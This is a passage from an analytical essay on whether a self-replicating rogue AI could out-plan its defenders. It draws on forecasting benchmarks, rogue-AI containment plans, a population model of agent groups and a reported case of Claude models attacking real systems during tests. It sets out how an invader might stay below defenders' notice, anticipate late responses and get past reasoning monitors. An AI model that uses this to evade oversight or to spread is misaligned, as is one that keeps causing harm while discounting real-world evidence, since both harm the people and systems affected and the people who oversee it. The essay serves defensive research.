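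But the operators had also given the machines a way to pass updates directly to one another. In April they used it to install a program that sent spam and another that sold fake security software. The April version of the worm deleted itself in May, and no larger attack followed. The operators may have decided that it had attracted too much attention.

The coalition kept the operators from using most of what they had built, but it did not clean the infected machines. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology estimated in 2015 that about a million computers still carried the worm. That number fell slowly, partly because owners replaced old machines.

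The contest with Conficker gives some support to the optimistic inference, since defenders who could predict the worm's next move prevented much of the harm. But all of Conficker's foresight came from its human operators, and the coalition succeeded mainly by cutting the worm off from them. A self-spreading AI could carry its planner in every copy, so blocking addresses would not stop it from planning.

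### How well people have foreseen AI

Defenders can prepare for an AI system only if they have some idea of what it will be able to do. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

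| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
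| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most people did, but his early forecasts were still too low. He thinks this was partly because nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, though it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on the curve that progress tends to follow. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

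Todd was judging his own forecasts, and most of the measures track skill at set tasks rather than at evading people. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. But when they were wrong about AI's abilities, they nearly always underestimated them. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores in the nineties until 2030, so a defence timed to his forecast would have come more than three years late.

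Forecasting errors do more harm when projects take a long time. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that the United States made its defence plans during decades when almost nobody expected capable AI. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They also show that a sound forecast would have been hard to make. At the 1994–2016 rate of progress, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

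### Precautions that need no prediction

Forecasts matter less if ordinary precautions keep working. In the two-port example, the raider and the defender have to guess each other's choices only because the defender has one garrison. If the defender could protect both ports, it would not matter which one the raider chose.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They could find in minutes an unprotected entry point that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for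 years.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the evidence is about people using AI tools, not an AI acting on its own. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect. The agency warned that this might change if later tools put more weight on stealth, and it can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. A known precaution also protects only those who take it, and some owners had not installed Microsoft's fix before Conficker arrived.

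A week later, the NCSC called for a stronger response. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Standard precautions may therefore still work, but defenders have much less time to take them.

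### Plans for a rogue AI

Some researchers have begun to plan for an AI that has already escaped human control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents from deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Against an AI that resists, he proposes increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system to cutting networks and, in the worst case, shutting down electricity grids.

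He expects a capable rogue AI to anticipate these measures. It might leave dormant copies that would restart once people restored the networks, so he wants responders to eliminate the threat before relaxing any of the measures. The best time to act would be soon after an escape, while the AI still depended on identifiable computers and had not yet spread.

An AI with foresight might also be easier to deter than an invader without it, but only if it wants to avoid the losses it foresees. Karlsefni could decide, in effect, that Vinland was too well defended, a judgment potato blight cannot make. Gruetzemacher argues that credible plans and sturdy infrastructure would make an AI less certain that a takeover would succeed. Generous and colleagues are less hopeful, because an AI's motives would differ from those of human opponents and it might be impossible to threaten.

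Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the think tank RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them, might not work against shielded equipment, and could look to other countries like the start of a nuclear war.
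- Shutting down the internet would slow the AI but not remove it, and the network has too many redundant routes for anyone to close them all quickly.
- Specialised AI programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer compares releasing the competing kind to introducing an invasive pest.

He finds the AI programs the most promising of the three but still highly speculative, and concludes that people should coordinate before a crisis. RAND has also run an exercise in which participants advised an American president during a worldwide cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that present capabilities would be insufficient, and they wanted a detailed plan to exist before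 the attack came. An invader that could disguise its identity might therefore divide its opponents without needing allies among them, as Cortés did. (The three works are less independent than they look, since Vermeer co-wrote the exercise report and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper.)

A rogue AI trained on public writing might have read all of these plans. Gruetzemacher proposes relying on measures that work even if the AI knows about them. For example, defenders could require people to approve a machine's actions with cryptographic keys held in secure hardware, or install physical switches that let people cut the power. People would not have to outsmart the AI, just as the defender with two garrisons does not have to out-guess the raider. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that such defences would also help against an obedient AI serving a hostile state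 or a company trying to seize power.

### When one side sees further

Someone who fears a rogue AI can reply that a defender may have some foresight without matching the attacker's, just as chess beginners look ahead but still lose to grandmasters. The two-port example suggests that an attacker might need only a small advantage. If the raider could correctly tell which port was garrisoned 80% of the time, and the defender kept the same odds of guarding each port, the raider's average take would rise from 3.75 to 6. A defender who knew how accurate the raider's information was could guard Northport more often, but that would only lower the take to about 5.2.

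Even against the best possible defence, the raider would need to guess right only about 55% of the time to cover the cost of 4 per raid. The threshold is this low because the example sets that cost barely above what an evenly matched raider takes. When attack and defence are so closely balanced, slightly better forecasting could turn a losing campaign into a profitable one. Researchers can partly measure how much better than people an AI would be at forecasting.

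Defenders can use AI too. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC said that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Futurescot reports that Britain also plans to use advanced AI to find and respond to threats nationwide.

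David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will probably still benefit more for a while, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Once defenders find a flaw, they also have to install the fix on every vulnerable machine, often without interrupting a hospital or a factory, while an attacker needs only one machine that they missed.

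Vermeer thinks defenders could have one advantage over an escaped AI, which would have to scrounge for computing power on stolen machines while an AI built to hunt it could use whole data centres. If more computing power lets an AI plan better, the defenders' AI might plan further ahead than the invader, at least early in the invader's spread. But Vermeer doubts that an AI under firm human control could beat one without such limits, unless the extra computing power made up the difference.

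## How well AI systems foresee and counter opposition

A spreading AI's gain from foresight would depend on how much better it predicted its opponents than they predicted it. Nobody seems to have measured that directly, but researchers now regularly compare how well AI systems and skilled people predict world events, and they track the length of tasks the systems can complete without help.

### Forecasting contests

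Most of these comparisons use the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.3² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points in late 2025, or about one year of AI progress. The institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

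The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a level AI reached a few months earlier than expected. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

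Some of the test's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up on the data questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the median superforecaster on the platform questions.

There is good reason to doubt that this settles the matter. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put superforecasters ahead by 80.3 to 75.8 on platform questions, on a scale from 0 to 100 where always guessing even odds scores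 50.

Entrants also see the current market price for each platform question. In *The Copier Line*, the forum writer Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants by 11 August had scored worse than that price. None had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for luck. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would seem to beat it at the usual 5% standard. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have outranked most of the others. The superforecasters did not demonstrably beat it either, so matching them on these questions is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds.

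The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the outdated human scores by setting ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's points per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
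| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two equally skilled teams would have a gap at least as large as the summer one more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

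AI systems have also done well in open forecasting contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that when he checked the summer Metaculus Cup standings in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places. One of them was in first place with 661 points, while the best human had 621. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

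In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. He also says that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that was only as accurate as superforecasters could make far more forecasts, although its opponents could use similar AIs.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

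In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that elections have a high "irreducible error" that comes from chance, and that skilled people already forecast close to that limit. In chess, by contrast, computers dominate because fast calculation decides the game.

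The Brier score makes the idea precise. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the forecaster's average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Here p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the part that a better forecaster can remove. When p is 70%, nobody can average below 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, so saying 70% instead would improve the score by only 0.01.

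The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The Metaculus bots improved greatly between 2025 and spring 2026, then barely improved after that. This could mean they are approaching a ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may surpass the median superforecaster. The prediction will be wrong if AI systems pull well ahead of teams of skilled people over the next few years.

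Even a firm limit on forecasting accuracy would depend on what the forecaster knows. An outsider might give a 70% chance that a company will take a server offline on Friday, while someone who has read the company's maintenance schedule knows whether it will. An AI already inside the company's network could read the schedule and make better forecasts without becoming more intelligent.

Defenders can also make themselves harder to predict. If a garrison commander randomly picks which port to defend, with the right odds, a raider cannot predict the choice any better by reasoning better, though a spy in the garrison could reveal it.

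Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which an invader might try with its opponents. Existing tests provide little evidence for or against this, because most involve little or no sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity.

### Predicting how an opponent will respond

An invader also needs to predict how its opponents will respond if it acts in a particular way. Forecasters call questions of this kind conditional. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to think AI systems are still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but expect gradual improvement. They would not guess whether the systems do better than an average smart person.

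Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an invader's records show that copies that spread slowly survive longer. Slow spreading might help them avoid attention, or they might have been in neglected networks, where there were few machines to spread to and nobody was looking for them. If the second explanation is right, slowing down in a well-guarded network would not help.

Separating cause from coincidence requires replaying the same situation with a single change. The institute's researchers are doing this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, alter one thing and see what follows. The game is simpler than the real world, but these experiments may show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

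AI systems, like humans, also tend to underestimate AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human forecasters and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. An invader with the same tendency would underestimate the tools its opponents were about to get.

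### Working for longer without help

Countering an opponent takes a series of steps, so it matters how long an AI system can pursue a goal before it goes wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

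The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, though they were improving in relevant abilities such as working on their own. It estimated that they could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour. By April the comparable figure, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, was three hours. In May, according to a paper that Crawley and Tanaka cite, Alena Air and colleagues reported that language models could hack and self-replicate without human help. The report's description of the trend has held up well, but its estimate of current abilities is out of date.

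Progress is slower where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

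A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and try again, so it can complete a long task largely by trial and error. But an intruder that wants to know whether the defenders will notice a move may have only one chance to find out. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that a system can plan 27 hours ahead against an opponent.

The system also fails half the time on tasks at the horizon. If an invasion required five such tasks in a row, and each succeeded or failed independently, a single copy would complete all five about 3% of the time. If 100 copies tried separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96%. But nearly all the others would fail, and their failures could alert the defenders. Copies of one model would probably also fail in similar ways, so extra attempts would help less.

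### Attacks on real systems during tests

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic analysed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the real internet. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the models could pursue a goal for a long time.

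Anthropic identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept going even when their actions could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to hide what they had done, work with other agents or pursue anything beyond the exercise.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the setting as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with stronger clues that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to read the same evidence as real when Anthropic showed it to them piece by piece, without the history of the task.

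The model could often recognise the danger when it had no task to finish, so pursuing the task seems to have distorted its judgment. An invader with this fault might discount signs of opposition even if it scored well in a forecasting contest. The other models had related weaknesses. One tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

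An invader that expected people to investigate would probably have hidden its tracks or avoided the attack. These models did neither, which suggests that they were not planning for opposition. But this evidence may be weak, because Anthropic had told them that there was no one outside to oppose them. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily if it was told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is one hint that it was sensitive to an audience.

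Defenders were still slow to notice. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found at least six months after it happened. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's talk of a simulation persuaded the monitor too. A system may therefore get past its opponents without intending to. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

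In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts how well these figures predict real-world behaviour, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The lack of coordination may not be typical, since the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shared what they found and attacked together.

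### Copies that cannot evolve

Rabbits recovered from two viruses without foresight, because resistant survivors bred. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that an AI spreading by copying its weights could not adapt this way, because exact copies have no variation for natural selection to work on. It would have to rely on reasoning, or on notes and tools that its copies changed as they learned.

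Other ways of reproducing do allow evolution. Hintze built very small language models that produce the code and data for training their own offspring. Over three generations, 14 to 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest carried errors, and in the simplest version every error was fatal. When he added text that did nothing, some errors passed to later generations. In his experiments, selection improved these small models, but this kind of reproduction is still too expensive for a large model.

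He also expects that people could easily detect a current large model spreading in secret because it needs so much computing power, though better hardware or algorithms may change that. Easy detection would help defenders remove copies, and whether the number of copies could grow depends heavily on how fast defenders remove them.

### When a group of agents can grow

Crawley and Tanaka's model, which showed earlier how losses can outpace growth, also describes how the chance of success depends on the size of the group. Its full form is

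τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

The new term, τ, is the average length of an attempt. As before, p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share lost.

The group grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and the group loses 10% of its agents per attempt, attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time. If it loses 30%, they must succeed more than 60% of the time.

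When agents work alone, their number makes no difference, because ten thousand agents have the same individual chance of success as ten. When they cooperate, they can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β).

p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size, below which a group shrinks.

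In their main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so a doubling cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The critical size is then about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them die out, although 500 of the same agents would spread. Changing the losses and β shows how much the answer depends on them:

| Benefit of cooperation (β) | Critical size if losses are 10% | Critical size if losses are 30% |
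|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 463 | about 185 billion |
| 0.2 | 29 | 923 |

If cooperation helps only a little, tripling the losses makes growth practically impossible. If it helps more, a large deployment could still pass the threshold for growth after the same increase. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents and got 0.025 to 0.069 on a hacking test and 0.11 to 0.33 on a web search test. Each estimate rests on three data points, and neither test involves adding agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka want companies to increase group sizes gradually under controlled conditions and to re-estimate the critical size for every new model.

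#### Adding enemies to the model

The model holds μ fixed and resources unlimited, so enemies do not accumulate, and a group that passes the critical size grows without limit. Crawley and Tanaka consider one natural limit on growth. If members of large groups interfered with each other and the groups could not split up, they could grow only within a range of sizes, from about 761 to 2,610 agents in their example.

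Suppose instead that the loss rate μ rises with the group's size N. If β is 0.2 and the group loses 10% per attempt plus another percentage point for every 100 agents, the critical size rises only from 29 to about 30. But the group now stops growing at about 2,340 agents, where losses match additions, so enemies limit its size without causing a bust.

A bust requires the defenders to respond late. If their response reflects the group's size more than about six attempts earlier, that size no longer settles. With a lag of ten attempts, the group grows to roughly 10,000 before its losses exceed its gains. It then falls below the critical size within about a dozen attempts and dies out. Groups below the critical size can't sustain themselves, so a deep enough crash is permanent, whereas Australia's rabbits recovered from their crashes.

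An invader with foresight could avoid that crash by anticipating the delayed response and stopping near 2,340. It could also reduce its losses by attracting less attention, and with half as much attention per agent it would level off at about 5,160. Both strategies depend on conditional forecasts of how defenders will respond, which AI systems currently make less well than ordinary forecasts.

Defenders gain most from acting early. In this example, doubling the basic loss rate from 10% to 20% would raise the critical size from about 30 agents to about 160. Defenders would have to make that change based on a forecast, before they saw anything spreading. An invader that knew the critical size could wait until it had enough agents to exceed it, if it could stay hidden that long.
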